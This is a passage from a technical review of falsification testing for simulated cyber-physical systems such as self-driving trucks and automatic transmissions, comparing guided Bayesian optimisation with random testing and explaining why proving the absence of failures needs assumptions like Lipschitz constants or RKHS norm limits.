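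It is hard to fit the same process to both a flat plain and a steep pit. Ramezani and colleagues reduce this problem with TuRBO, a method that fits the process only inside a box around the best point found so far. The box doubles in size after a run of improvements and halves when the search stalls. Closely spaced tests also make K almost impossible to invert accurately, so Frazier recommends adding a small number such as 10^−6 to each diagonal entry.

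In ISOLATED, every result is 1 until a test lands in the disc, so the search has no slope to follow and chooses the same points as it would for a system without failures. If the disc is equally likely to be anywhere, n such points have a chance of at most n in a million of hitting it. For 3,000 tests that limit is 0.3%, the same as the chance for random testing. Even a perfectly regular layout would need about 1.2 million tests to be certain of a hit, far more than a standard Gaussian process can handle.

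Expected improvement cannot guide the search if the tester estimates the kernel's parameters from the data and all the results so far are identical. Bull explains that the estimated variance is then zero, which makes the expected improvement zero at every point. Bull suggests picking the next point at random in that case, which turns the guided search into random testing.

Requirements about discrete events come close to this extreme. Ramezani and colleagues tested a simulated automatic transmission for which a counterexample is any input that puts it in gears 1, 2, 3, 3 and 2 during five set periods. The robustness value is one of two constants, depending on whether the sequence occurs. Standard Bayesian optimisation found no counterexample in 20 runs of 1,000 simulations each. In a newer falsification method, *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), the surrogate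 also gives no useful direction for requirements about gears, and the search falls back on unguided sampling.

### Why guided tests are not a random sample

The zero-failure formula requires independent draws from the operational distribution, so a tester cannot apply it to 3,000 clean guided tests.

Yarotsky (2011), in *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement*, writes each new test as a function of all earlier points and results. With expected improvement or the lower confidence bound, the initial points therefore determine every later test, apart from any random tie-breaking. If the system has ten inputs and the search begins with 20 random points, as in the setup of Ramezani and colleagues, the other 2,980 tests in the campaign follow from those 20. The tester may enter the 20 in the formula, which gives a bound of 13.9% at 95% confidence. Even that bound applies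 to the failure volume, because Ramezani and colleagues draw their initial points uniformly. The rule of Silvetti and colleagues draws each test at random, but from probabilities that change after every result and favour predicted failures.

The error can be large when a search stays near the wrong local minimum. Let the input x run from −1 to 1 with a uniform operational distribution, and let the robustness value be 1.1 − exp(−x²). This system is safe because its lowest robustness value is 0.1, at x = 0. Yarotsky ran expected improvement with a Gaussian kernel on the same function without the constant 1.1, starting at 0. The next four tests were at −0.63, 0.77, 0.23 and −0.1. The tenth test was within 10^−43 of 0, and Yarotsky proved that the tests converge to 0.

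Suppose the robustness value also has a smooth dip for inputs between 0.3 and 0.7 and is negative between 0.4 and 0.6, so the system now fails on 10% of inputs. None of the ten tests lies in the dip, so they return the same values as before and the search follows the same path towards 0. If the search stays near 0 for 3,000 tests, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure probability. Random testing would have a 95% chance of exposing the failure within 29 tests.

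Yarotsky's case is extreme, with one input, a very smooth kernel and a calculation that needed 300-digit arithmetic. Yarotsky recommends rougher kernels and notes that occasional tests from a fixed, evenly spread sequence would restore convergence. Vazquez and Bect (2007), in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm*, proved that expected improvement eventually tests arbitrarily close to every point if the kernel meets mild conditions and f belongs to the class of functions that the kernel describes. Their result concerns an endless search, so it gives no bound after 3,000 tests, and it assumes a fixed kernel. Bull showed that when the tester estimates the kernel's parameters by the standard method, the search may never find the minimum of some smooth functions.

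If failures have slopes around them, as in SLOPING, a guided search that finds no failures is stronger evidence of their absence than a random sample that finds none, because it concentrates on the points where failure looks most likely. If 64 evenly spread tests all return 1, there is no slope of that width away from the edges of the square, whereas knowing only that 3,000 random tests passed cannot exclude one. The advantage depends on those slopes, and in ISOLATED the same 64 results would be almost no evidence that failures are absent.

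## How many simulations each method needs to find a failure

Random testing needs 1/p simulations on average to find its first counterexample, where p is the failure probability. Guided search has no such formula, because the number of simulations it needs depends on how the robustness value changes near the failures. The estimate of 70 simulations for SLOPING applies to an invented function whose slope helps the search. On real driving software and standard test problems, guided searches have sometimes found failures that thousands of random tests missed, but at other times they needed nearly ten times as many simulations as random testing.

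### A commercial truck planner

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway, and a collision counts as a failure. At every time step, the test adds an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors follow a normal distribution that represents the worst sensor the specification would allow, so real sensors should be more accurate.

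Random testing produced no collision in 2,000 simulated drives. By the zero-failure formula, the failure probability under this error distribution is at most 0.15%, with 95% confidence. A simple textbook driver model crashed in 40.1% of drives under the same kind of random test, so two or three drives would usually have been enough to find a crash.

Warner and colleagues then tried two guided methods. *Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to choose the errors. It rewards more probable errors more highly and penalizes a drive that ends without a collision, with a penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* trains a generative model on sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, and retrains on those. Both methods learn which errors to inject rather than predicting the result of an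 untested drive, so neither is a surrogate of the robustness value. But both learn from the smallest distance, so they too need that distance to shrink as the errors get closer to causing a collision.

After training on 1,000 drives each, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further drives and diffusion-based sampling in 3.1%. During training, the rates were 87.7% and 2.4%. A fair comparison with random sampling should include the training drives, which brings each method's total to 1,300, against 2,000 for random sampling.

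Before that, Warner and colleagues had tried 15 settings of adaptive stress testing for 300 drives each. These 4,500 drives are more than twice the number given to random sampling, but they do not overturn the result, because a tester who skipped the tuning would still have found failures. All 15 settings produced collisions within their 300 drives, including the two worst, where only 3% of drives ended in one. The greater uncertainty is that they report no repeated training runs and trained on only one scenario.

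### Saving detailed simulations

A surrogate can also save simulations by replacing the simulator whenever its prediction is clear enough. Sorokin and colleagues compared this approach with their own method, SimFusion, which uses a second, faster simulator instead. All the methods they compared used the same evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines and varies the most dangerous scenarios found so far. They differed only in how they evaluated a new scenario:

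- The plain search ran every scenario in the detailed simulator.
- The surrogate-assisted search accepted a regression model's prediction if the whole error interval lay on the passing or the failing side, and otherwise ran the detailed simulator.
- SimFusion used a classifier to predict whether the fast simulator would give the same pass-or-fail result as the detailed one, and ran the fast simulator if so.

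Within each scenario, every method ran for the same time: 3 hours for emergency braking with three inputs, 2.5 hours for a cut-in with four, and 6 hours for a highway lane change with about ten. The table gives the average number of failures confirmed in the detailed simulator over six runs. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters to measure variety. The percentages are the share of clusters in which each method found at least one failure.

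| Scenario | Plain search | Surrogate-assisted | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 76 (60%) | 164 (11%) | 247 (94%) |
| Cut-in | 129 (83%) | 88 (17%) | 177 (100%) |
| Lane change | 16 (77%) | 37 (55%) | 44 (88%) |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the plain search and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate-assisted search. In the cut-in scenario, the surrogate-assisted search found fewer failures than the plain search, even though the surrogate let it evaluate 825 scenarios instead of 320.

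Much of SimFusion's lead over the plain search seems to come from having a faster simulator at all, although Sorokin and colleagues credit its classifier. In the emergency-braking and cut-in tests, SimFusion found only 17% more failures than a control version that chose between the two simulators at random. In the lane change, it found 22% more. The fast simulator also missed some failures, since 20% of a sample of emergency-braking scenarios that had passed in it failed when rerun in the detailed one.

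This experiment cannot show how any of the searches compares with random testing, because none of them chose all its scenarios at random. Failures were also common, occurring in 20% to 40% of the plain search's tests, so the results may not apply to rare ones.

### Standard test problems

The yearly ARCH competition compares falsification tools on shared simulation models and includes uniform random testing as a baseline. The latest results, in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), come from ten runs per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. Each team chose how to describe the input signals in one set of problems, and the format was fixed in the other. The results for the entry that used Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process date from 2025. That entry was at a disadvantage because it had to share one budget of 1,500 simulations among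 all the requirements of a model.

For a simulated automatic transmission with ten requirements, random testing did better than Bayesian optimisation on eight requirements with the free format, and each method did better on five with the fixed format. Many of these differences are too small to mean much after ten runs. The Bayesian method also chose its first 100 points without the surrogate, so the surrogate played no part in finding any failure in the first 100 simulations. The results below differ more clearly. They give the number of successful runs out of ten and the average number of simulations in those runs.

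| Requirement | Input format | Random testing | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | fixed | 0 | 5 (1,132) |
| Transmission: speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds if engine speed stays low | free | 10 (251) | 9 (545) |
| Magnet held in position by a neural network | free | 10 (39) | 10 (367) |
| Pacemaker: number of beats stays within limits | free | 8 (572) | 10 (201) |
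| Engine: air-fuel ratio recovers after a throttle change | fixed | 0 | 10 (102) |

On the engine problem, random testing found no failures in 15,000 simulations, while Bayesian optimisation typically found one with the first or second point that the surrogate chose. Ramezani and colleagues point out that a Gaussian process with many inputs is least certain at the edges of the input space, so the search tends to go there, which may explain the difference. The engine problem has 11 inputs, and only about 2 in 100 million uniform random points have all 11 in the top or bottom tenth of their ranges.

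For the speed limit, a tool that uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs beat both methods, finding a violation in its first simulation in all ten runs. Full throttle is an obvious input to try early, and because the benchmark is public, it may also have been in the model's training data. Khandait and colleagues conclude that no tool has a definitive advantage over the others.

Ramezani and colleagues ran a larger comparison of surrogates on problems with 2 to 40 inputs, with 20 runs per problem and at most 1,000 simulations per run. They included a simple baseline that alternates between corners of the input space and uniform random points. They divided 24 problems into 13 that this baseline solved in every run and 11 that it failed to solve in at least one run, including eight that it never solved. The table shows the average share of successful runs.

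| Method | 13 problems the baseline always solved | The other 11 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Corners and random points | 100% | 9% |
| One Gaussian process for the whole input space | 97% | 16% |
| TuRBO (process fitted near the best point), lower confidence bound | 79% | 80% |
| Line search, without a surrogate | 91% | 65% |

The baseline's scores follow largely from how Ramezani and colleagues sorted the problems. The table shows that the other methods' scores depend heavily on where the failures are. A Gaussian process for the whole space tests many edges and corners, so it does well when the failures are there and badly otherwise. TuRBO rarely visits corners, but it found most of the failures elsewhere. Line search, which samples along random lines through the input space without a surrogate, succeeded in 79% of runs over all 24 problems, the same as TuRBO. On these problems the benefit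 came from using the robustness value to guide the search, which can be done with or without a surrogate.

In an earlier experiment, Ghosh and colleagues tested a controller for the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a weak car must climb a hill. A search that used a single, badly specified Gaussian process as its surrogate did worse than random sampling.

### When guidance pays

Guided search needs a robustness value that changes gradually as the inputs approach a failure. In the truck tests, the smallest distance between the vehicles shrinks gradually as the errors get worse, so the guided methods could learn from near misses. This advantage largely disappears when the robustness value changes abruptly. For the gear-sequence requirement, whose robustness takes only two values, the versions of TuRBO tested by Ramezani and colleagues succeeded in 25% to 45% of runs, while testing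 corners and random points succeeded in 30%.

The slope can also lead a search away from failures. Ramezani and colleagues included an artificial two-input problem in which the failures lie in one corner of the input square and the slope points away from that corner over most of the square. In the hardest version, TuRBO with the lower confidence bound found a failure in 55% of runs, while the corner-and-random baseline found one in every run, after 121 simulations on average.

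The number of inputs affects random testing only through how rare the failure is, but describing the same behaviour with more inputs can make the failure much rarer. Ramezani and colleagues tested one transmission requirement using 8 numbers to describe the pedal positions over time, and again using 40. The single Gaussian process and the corner-and-random baseline both found a failure in every run with 8 numbers but in none with 40. TuRBO found one in every run of both versions, but needed an average of 242 simulations with 40 numbers, compared with 38 with 8.

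The number of simulations a guided search needs depends on how many independent directions affect the result. The braking test of Ghosh and colleagues has a hundred sensor readings, each off by up to 10%. Suppose the car crashes if the average error exceeds 3%. The problem then has 100 inputs but only one direction that matters, and a search that finds it can push all the readings the same way. Random sampling that draws the errors independently and uniformly would produce such an average less than once in ten million tests, because the errors largely cancel out. If the crash instead required a particular combination of a hundred unrelated errors, the search would have to learn many more directions, and a few hundred simulations would give it little help.

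In many of the remaining cases, cost determines which method to use. Each random drive by Warner and colleagues took 47 seconds on a computer that rents for $1.20 an hour, or about 1.6 cents per drive. The table shows the costs at these prices for three failure probabilities.

| Failure probability | Random drives needed on average | Cost | Time on 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | $1.60 | under 1 minute |
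| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | $160 | 8 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $15,700 | 13 hours |

At the same price, a guided search of 70 simulations would cost $1.10 and take 55 minutes if the simulations had to run one after another. Random testing would be faster for the first two failures but would cost more. Guided search becomes preferable much sooner for a tester who has only one computer or whose simulations take an hour each. A million hour-long simulations would cost over a million dollars even at this rental price. Some guided methods, such as TuRBO, can reduce the waiting time by choosing several tests at once.

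This comparison assumes that the guided search works. A tester who doesn't know whether the failure has a slope could run the 70 simulations and find nothing. But 70 simulations is far fewer than a million random tests, so it usually makes sense to try a guided search first when looking for a failure.

### What the counts hide

Published averages often leave out unsuccessful runs. One transmission requirement in the ARCH competition is that a car must stay in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With the free input format, random testing found a failure in 3 of 10 runs and Bayesian optimisation in 6 of 10. The successful runs took 932 simulations on average for random testing and 1,008 for Bayesian optimisation. If every unsuccessful run counts as 1,500 simulations, random testing used about 4,400 simulations per failure found and Bayesian optimisation about 2,000.

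Counting training time can change which method finds failures faster. To train SimFusion's classifier, Sorokin and colleagues spent 7.4 hours running scenarios in both simulators. They divide this time among six searches, which raises the time per emergency-braking failure from 44 to 62 seconds. If a tester ran only one search, each failure would take about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds of the plain search, which needs no training. Training the classifier therefore saves time only if the tester can reuse it, and a software update may make it out of date.

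Simulation counts rarely reflect the human effort of setting up a search. Khandait and colleagues report that one team in the ARCH competition reverse-engineered each model to write hints for its search, and another set the size of its initial data set by trial and error. Such work is legitimate, but it uses knowledge that a tester facing a new system would first have to acquire.

Comparing a method only with uniform random sampling can make it look better than it is, because random points almost never combine extreme values of many inputs, and extreme values cause many failures. In *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report*, Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2022) say that a tool that tries simple, extreme inputs first is a more reasonable baseline than random sampling. Test problems can also be too easy to show differences between methods. The organisers dropped a wind-turbine model that year because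 all the tools had falsified it in most of their attempts.

The failures found may be extremely improbable. In Warner and colleagues' results, the log probability density of the error sequences that led to a collision averaged −2,870 for adaptive stress testing and −1,491 for diffusion-based sampling. If these are natural logarithms, a typical sequence from adaptive stress testing was about 10^599 times less probable than one from diffusion-based sampling. The factor is so large because small exaggerations multiply over many time steps. Diffusion-based sampling found far fewer collisions, but their probabilities were similar to those of ordinary random drives, so they are likely to be a better guide to the risk in use.

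Diffusion-based sampling found nine collisions in 300 drives. Warner and colleagues classify four of them as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can, which leaves five planner failures.

A large number of failures can also consist mostly of near-copies. The failures that adaptive stress testing found fell into three groups. In the emergency-braking tests of Sorokin and colleagues, the surrogate-assisted search found 164 failures and the plain search found 76, but the surrogate-assisted search covered only 11% of the clusters, compared with 60% for the plain search. A developer would probably learn more from the plain search's failures.

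A search can become narrower as its surrogate improves. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested software that controls three pursuers in a simulated chase. The software fails if the pursuers do not catch their prey in time. The surrogate, a neural network with 60 inputs, predicts the probability of failure. They first trained it on data from a million tests of a different version of the software, then updated it during 150,000 tests of the version they were examining. They measured the surrogate's coverage on a separate sample of 200,000 tests with known results.

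One experiment ran only tests that the surrogate expected to fail. At the start, 6% of the cases the surrogate selected from a separate sample were real failures, and it selected 56% of all the failures in that sample. By the end, 35% of its selections were real failures, but it selected only 10% of all the failures, so the search would no longer test about 90% of them.

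## Why ruling out failures between tests needs an assumption

If neither random tests nor a guided search finds a failure, the tester still knows the robustness value only at the points tested. To rule out failures at all the other points, the tester must assume some limit on how much the value can change between tested points.

### A failure that fits every result

Suppose n tests of a system all pass, and the inputs can vary continuously. The following steps construct a second system that gives the same n results but fails on an untested input.

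1. Pick any untested point z. Because the number of tests is finite, the nearest one lies at some distance r greater than zero.
2. Take the original function f and subtract a cone centred on z. The cone has height f(z) + 1 at z and shrinks to zero at distance r.
3. The new function equals −1 at z, so z is a counterexample.
4. Every test lies at distance r or more from z, where the cone has no height, so the new function agrees with all n results.

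The tester cannot tell from the results which of the two systems produced them. The new function is continuous if f is, so knowing that the system is continuous does not help.

Choosing the tests cleverly does not help either. A guided search picks each point using the earlier results, which are the same for both systems, so it runs the same tests on both. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, use this fact to prove how many tests a search needs. Random tests do not depend on the system at all, so some untested point z is always available. (A computer can represent only finitely many points, but two inputs of 53 bits each already allow 8 × 10^31 combinations.)

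This argument does not undermine claims that failures are rare. A function that is negative everywhere except at the n tested points also fits the results, but random draws would have had almost no chance of hitting exactly those points. A system that can fail is likely to pass a large random sample only if its failure probability is low, and the zero-failure bound quantifies how low.

### What a known Lipschitz constant adds

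The Lipschitz constant L limits how much the robustness value can change per unit of distance. If a test returns v, the value at distance r is at least v − Lr. This is positive when r is less than v/L, so the test rules out failures at all points closer than that. With v = 1 and L = 10, it rules out failures at distances less than 0.1.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule to tune physical equipment without trying an unsafe setting. It allows for a measurement error of at most E, which reduces the radius to (v − E)/L.

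To support a claim that no failures exist, the cleared balls must cover the whole input space. The simplest way is to scale every input to run from 0 to 1, divide the space into equal cells and test the centre of each. With d inputs, the corners of a cell lie √d/2 times its side length from the centre, so a ball of radius 0.1 covers the cell only if the side is shorter than 0.2/√d. For two inputs, this limit is about 0.141, which requires eight cells along each axis, or 64 tests.

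| Inputs | Cells along each axis | Tests in the grid | Lower limit for any arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 32 |
| 5 | 12 | 248,832 | about 19,000 |
| 10 | 16 | about 1.1 trillion | about 3.9 billion |

The last column is the volume of the input space divided by the volume of one ball. Actually covering the space takes more tests than this because the balls overlap and extend past its edges.

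Random testing needs 2,995 tests without a failure to support the claim that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000, however many inputs the simulation has. With ten inputs, those tests would rule out failures in less than a millionth of the space, even if the tester knew that L was 10. With two inputs and the same known L, they would almost certainly cover the whole space and prove that no failure exists. The region ruled out depends only on where the tests lie and what they return, so a guided test rules out as much as a random one at the same point.

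Sometimes a tester can reduce the number of inputs. If the result of the braking test with a hundred sensor readings depended only on their average, the tester could treat that average as the single input. With the same values of v and L, six tests would then be enough. But this requires a further assumption about the system, that only the average matters, which the tester would have to prove.

### The cost of small margins

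Only the ratio v/L matters, so a margin ten times smaller has the same effect as a slope ten times steeper. Either change multiplies the number of tests by roughly 10^d for d inputs. If every test returned 0.1 instead of 1, the grid would need 5,041 tests for two inputs, 17.6 billion for five and about 10^22 for ten.

A tester can save tests by using small cells only where the margin is small. Bachoc and colleagues analyse an algorithm that repeatedly splits the cell that could still contain the most extreme value. Rewritten for a search for the minimum, the number of tests needed to find it and prove it correct to within ε is nearly proportional to

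∫ dx / (f(x) − min f + ε)^d.

Regions where the value is far above the minimum add little to this integral. Suppose the margin is 1 over most of a two-input space but drops to 0.1 on 1% of it. A few hundred well-placed tests could then replace the 5,041. But with five inputs, covering that 1% would still take about 176 million tests.

Small margins are hard to avoid. No car can stop from 40 mph within 5 metres, so a claim that no failures exist can be true only if the declared input space excludes such cases. Just inside the border of that space, the car stops with almost no room to spare, so each test rules out failures in only a small region around it. Moving the border further from the unavoidable crashes reduces the number of tests the proof needs, but the claim then covers fewer situations.

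### Results that jump

If the robustness value jumps at some boundary, two points on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close together while their values stay far apart. The slope between them can therefore be arbitrarily large, so no finite L bounds it.

Collisions can cause such jumps. Suppose the requirement limits the speed of any impact. A car that misses an obstacle by a millimetre has an impact speed of zero, but in a slightly different run it hits the obstacle at 30 km/h. The smallest distance to the obstacle would change gradually between these runs, so measuring robustness differently sometimes removes the jump.

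Failures between tests are harder to rule out in software that switches between modes. The braking software that Dreossi and colleagues tested relied on its camera only beyond 30 metres, so a small change in distance could change which sensor controlled the brakes. On a gear-shifting problem in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020), the robustness value changes almost in discrete steps, and its slope can be zero between them. A neural network's scores may vary smoothly with the image, but software that acts on the highest score changes its decision abruptly when two scores cross.

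ISOLATED has a jump at the edge of its disc, so assuming L = 10 would be wrong. A tester who did so and ran the 64-test grid would almost certainly get 64 results of 1 and declare the system free of failures. Even if the function were continuous, with its value falling from 1 to 0 across a ring 0.001 wide, L would be at least 1,000 and the grid would need 501,264 tests.

A tester who knows where the switches are can divide the input space there and use a separate L on each side. That may work for a 30-metre threshold written in the code, but a neural network's decision boundaries are usually unknown. Fiedler and colleagues note that their rule also works with a more general limit on how far the value can fall over a given distance. Such a limit covers continuous functions that become infinitely steep at some points, but not functions that jump.

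### Where a Lipschitz constant could come from

Fiedler and colleagues favour L as a safety assumption because engineers can interpret it as a limit on a rate of change. Engineers can sometimes derive such a limit from physics. For a car that starts to brake after one second and then slows by 8 metres per second every second, each extra metre per second of speed lengthens the stopping distance by at most about 3.2 metres, for speeds up to 40 mph. This calculation assumes that the software always reacts within the same second, which is part of what the tests are meant to check.

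A program can sometimes calculate a valid limit from the equations of the simulated system. *Proving Abstractions of Dynamical Systems through Numerical Simulations* (2014) defines a *discrepancy function* as an upper limit on how far apart two runs can be, given the distance between their starting states and the time elapsed. The algorithm in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* (2015) covers all the starting states with balls, simulates one run from each ball and widens that run by the calculated limit. The widened runs together contain every possible run, and smaller balls give a tighter result. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot use this method because it requires the equations.

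The tool DryVR instead learns its discrepancy function from simulations. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) gives a *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") guarantee for this step: if the number of samples is at least (1/ε) ln(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned function is correct for all but a share ε of the starting points. For a share of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, this requires 2,996 samples, almost the same number as the zero-failure formula gives. DryVR's safety proof then assumes that the learned function is correct everywhere. Without that assumption, failures could remain in a small share of the starting points, so the proof no longer supports an absence claim.

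The steepest slope between any two tests, the most tempting estimate of L, is only a lower limit because no slope can exceed L, and it may be far too low. In 3,000 random tests of SLOPING, the steepest observed slope would be close to the true value of 10, but in ISOLATED it would almost certainly be 0. With L = 0, a single passing test would rule out failures in the entire input space.

Statistical corrections do not remove this problem. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a method that records the steepest slope in each of many batches of paired samples, fits a distribution to these maxima, and estimates the distribution's upper end. For ISOLATED, the steepest slope in nearly every batch would be 0. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, states that one cannot estimate an upper limit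 on L without sampling every point. Keslin instead constructs a lower confidence bound and proves that it approaches the true L as the number of test points grows.

With further assumptions about the function, one can calculate how many random samples are enough to bring the estimate close to L. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) gives a worst-case formula in which halving the tolerated shortfall multiplies the number of samples by 2^(2d−1), where d is the number of inputs. The factor is 8 for two inputs, 512 for five and 524,288 for ten.

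### Finding a minimum and proving that nothing is lower

A search can find the lowest point long before anyone can prove that it is the lowest. In Bachoc and colleagues' example of a constant function, the first test finds the minimum, but proving that no other value is lower by more than ε takes about (L/ε)^d tests. Published results on how quickly a search approaches the minimum therefore do not show how soon a tester can claim that no failures exist.

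Results on *certified* minima do apply to claims that no failure exists. Suppose the lowest value found so far is y*, which is positive. A proof that no value is zero or negative also proves that the gap between y* and the true minimum is less than y*. Proving the absence of failures therefore takes at least as many tests as certifying the minimum to that accuracy. Conversely, certifying that the gap is less than y* proves that there is no failure.

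*Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier, 2018) shows a similar asymmetry for a finite list of options with noisy results, where testing one option gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 64 options, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the tolerated error rate is 5%. If every option averages +1, the paper's formula implies that showing they are all positive takes at least 339 tests on average. If one option instead averages −1, the minimum for showing that not all are positive is about 5 tests, although a tester who doesn't know which option is negative will need more.

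The best way to choose tests also depends on whether any option fails. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that the lower-confidence-bound rule is optimal, for very small error rates, when every option is safe, but spends too many tests on safe options when one fails. Their method, Murphy sampling, always assumes that some option fails. It chooses the next option to test at random, with each option's chance equal to its probability of being the worst under that assumption. They proved that it divides its tests in the best proportions in both cases.

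### Lower bounds for noisy search

Tests on a continuous input space may also be noisy if the tester leaves chance events out of the inputs. The function f then gives the average robustness value at each point. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) proves lower bounds on the number of tests a search needs to find a point that is, on average, within ε of the best value. It assumes a limit B on the RKHS norm of f, a measure of how irregular f is relative to a kernel, instead of a Lipschitz constant.

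Their proof hides a narrow bump in a nearly flat function. For a search for the minimum, the bump becomes a dip of depth 2ε. If its width is w, there are about (1/w)^d separate places where it could be. The limit B prevents the dip from being arbitrarily narrow, and noise with standard deviation σ means that the search needs on the order of σ²/ε² tests at the right place to notice it. Multiplying the two gives these lower bounds on the number of tests T:

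Gaussian kernel: T ≥ c (σ²/ε²) (log(B/ε))^(d/2)

Matérn kernel: T ≥ c (σ²/ε²) (B/ε)^(d/ν)

The Matérn kernel allows rougher functions than the Gaussian kernel, and a smaller ν allows even rougher ones. The constant c has no stated value and can depend on the kernel and the number of inputs, so the formulas show how the required number of tests grows but not how many tests a campaign needs. The table shows how much each bound increases when ε is halved.

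| Inputs | Gaussian kernel, B/ε rising from 100 to 200 | Matérn kernel, ν = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 times | 7 times |
| 5 | 5.7 times | 16 times |
| 10 | 8.1 times | 64 times |

The bound grows more slowly for the Gaussian kernel because that kernel's norm rises very steeply as a dip narrows. The assumption itself rules out most of the places where a failure could go undetected.

Cai, Gomes and Scarlett (2021) point out in *Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits* that someone looking for a good setting may not mind missing a very small bump in the function. A tester who wants to claim that there are no counterexamples cannot ignore an equivalent dip, because it may be the only counterexample.

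The hidden-dip argument also applies to a verdict of "no failure". *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Cai and Scarlett, 2021) proves a lemma that covers any decision that must differ between two functions. Suppose a safe system has an average value of 0.1 everywhere, and a failing one has a dip to −0.1 somewhere. If σ is 0.5 and the tolerated error rate δ is 5%, the lemma requires about 27 tests at the place where the dip would be. If the dip could be in any of 64 separate places, the tester needs about 1,700 tests in total. The same reasoning gives lower bounds on the tests needed to claim absence, which grow like those of Scarlett and colleagues but with an extra factor of log(1/δ).

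Without noise, σ is zero and these bounds no longer require any tests. With the Matérn kernel, a dip can still leave the function unchanged everywhere else, so the search must visit every place where a dip could be. With the Gaussian kernel, a dip cannot be confined to one region, because a function that is exactly flat everywhere else has an infinite norm. In principle, the dip therefore affects every noise-free test, however slightly.

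When the simulation is noisy, even a proof that f is positive everywhere covers only the average result at each point. A system with an average margin of 0.1 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would fail in 42% of runs. To claim that no run can fail, the tester must include the chance events among the inputs, which increases d.

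## Gaussian-process confidence bounds as evidence of absence

Instead of assuming a Lipschitz constant, the tester can use a Gaussian process's lower confidence bound, μ(x) − βσ(x), to rule out failures between tests. If this bound is positive everywhere and β is large enough, no counterexample exists. Ghosh and colleagues proved a theorem that specifies how large β must be, but it requires a limit on how irregular the robustness value is, and engineers rarely have a way to obtain one.

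### The verification theorem

Let l₁(x), …, l_q(x) be the lower bounds for the separate margins and T the parse tree that combines them. According to the theorem, if

min over all x of T(l₁(x), …, l_q(x)) > 0,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the robustness value is positive at every point of the input space. The multiplier in each lower bound must be

β = ΣBᵢ + 4R √(1 + ln(1/δ) + ΣIᵢ).

Bᵢ is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of margin i, and R limits the size of the noise in the results. Iᵢ is the *information gain*, which measures how much the tests so far have reduced the uncertainty about margin i. For common kernels, it grows more slowly than the number of tests. The guarantee covers all stages of the campaign at once, so the tester can check the bound after every simulation and stop as soon as it is positive.

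Suppose one margin has B = 3, R = 0.1 and an information gain of 20. Then β is 4.96 for 95% confidence and only 5.36 for 99.9999% confidence, because δ appears inside a logarithm and a square root. Doubling B to 6 at 95% confidence raises β to 7.96. An error in B can therefore affect β much more than the choice of confidence level does.

If the simulator always returns the same value for the same input, R is zero and β is the sum of the norm limits, so the confidence level δ drops out of the formula. The conclusion is then certain if the premises hold, but no percentage describes how reliable it is if they don't.

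Ghosh and colleagues also derive how many tests suffice to bring the lowest value visited within ε of the true minimum. With the figures above and ε = 0.1, that number is about 85,000, which is too many for a standard Gaussian process. In their experiments, they count counterexamples and do not verify any system.

### What a norm limit rules out

Each kernel defines a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, or RKHS, of functions. The space contains weighted sums of kernel functions, f(x) = Σ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ), and the limits of such sums. The norm of a sum is the square root of ΣΣ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains the norm in terms of frequencies by writing f as a series of patterns with coefficients wⱼ. The squared norm is then Σ wⱼ²/λⱼ, where λⱼ is the weight the kernel gives to pattern j. Because λⱼ is tiny for patterns that vary rapidly, even a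 little rapid variation makes the norm large.

With a Gaussian kernel and s = 1, a function that equals 1 at one point and −1 at another has a norm of at least 1.4 if the points are three length scales apart. At one length scale the minimum is 2.3, and at a tenth of a length scale it is 20.

For results without noise, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the bound

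|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x) √(‖f‖² − ‖μ‖²) ≤ σ(x) ‖f‖,

where ‖f‖ is the norm of the true function and ‖μ‖ is the norm of the prediction, which the tester can compute. Suppose the prediction at some point is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.1. With a norm limit of 1, the simpler form of the bound guarantees a value of at least 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15, so the point is safe. With a limit of 3, the lower bound is −0.05 and the tester cannot decide without running more simulations. The test results are the same in both cases.

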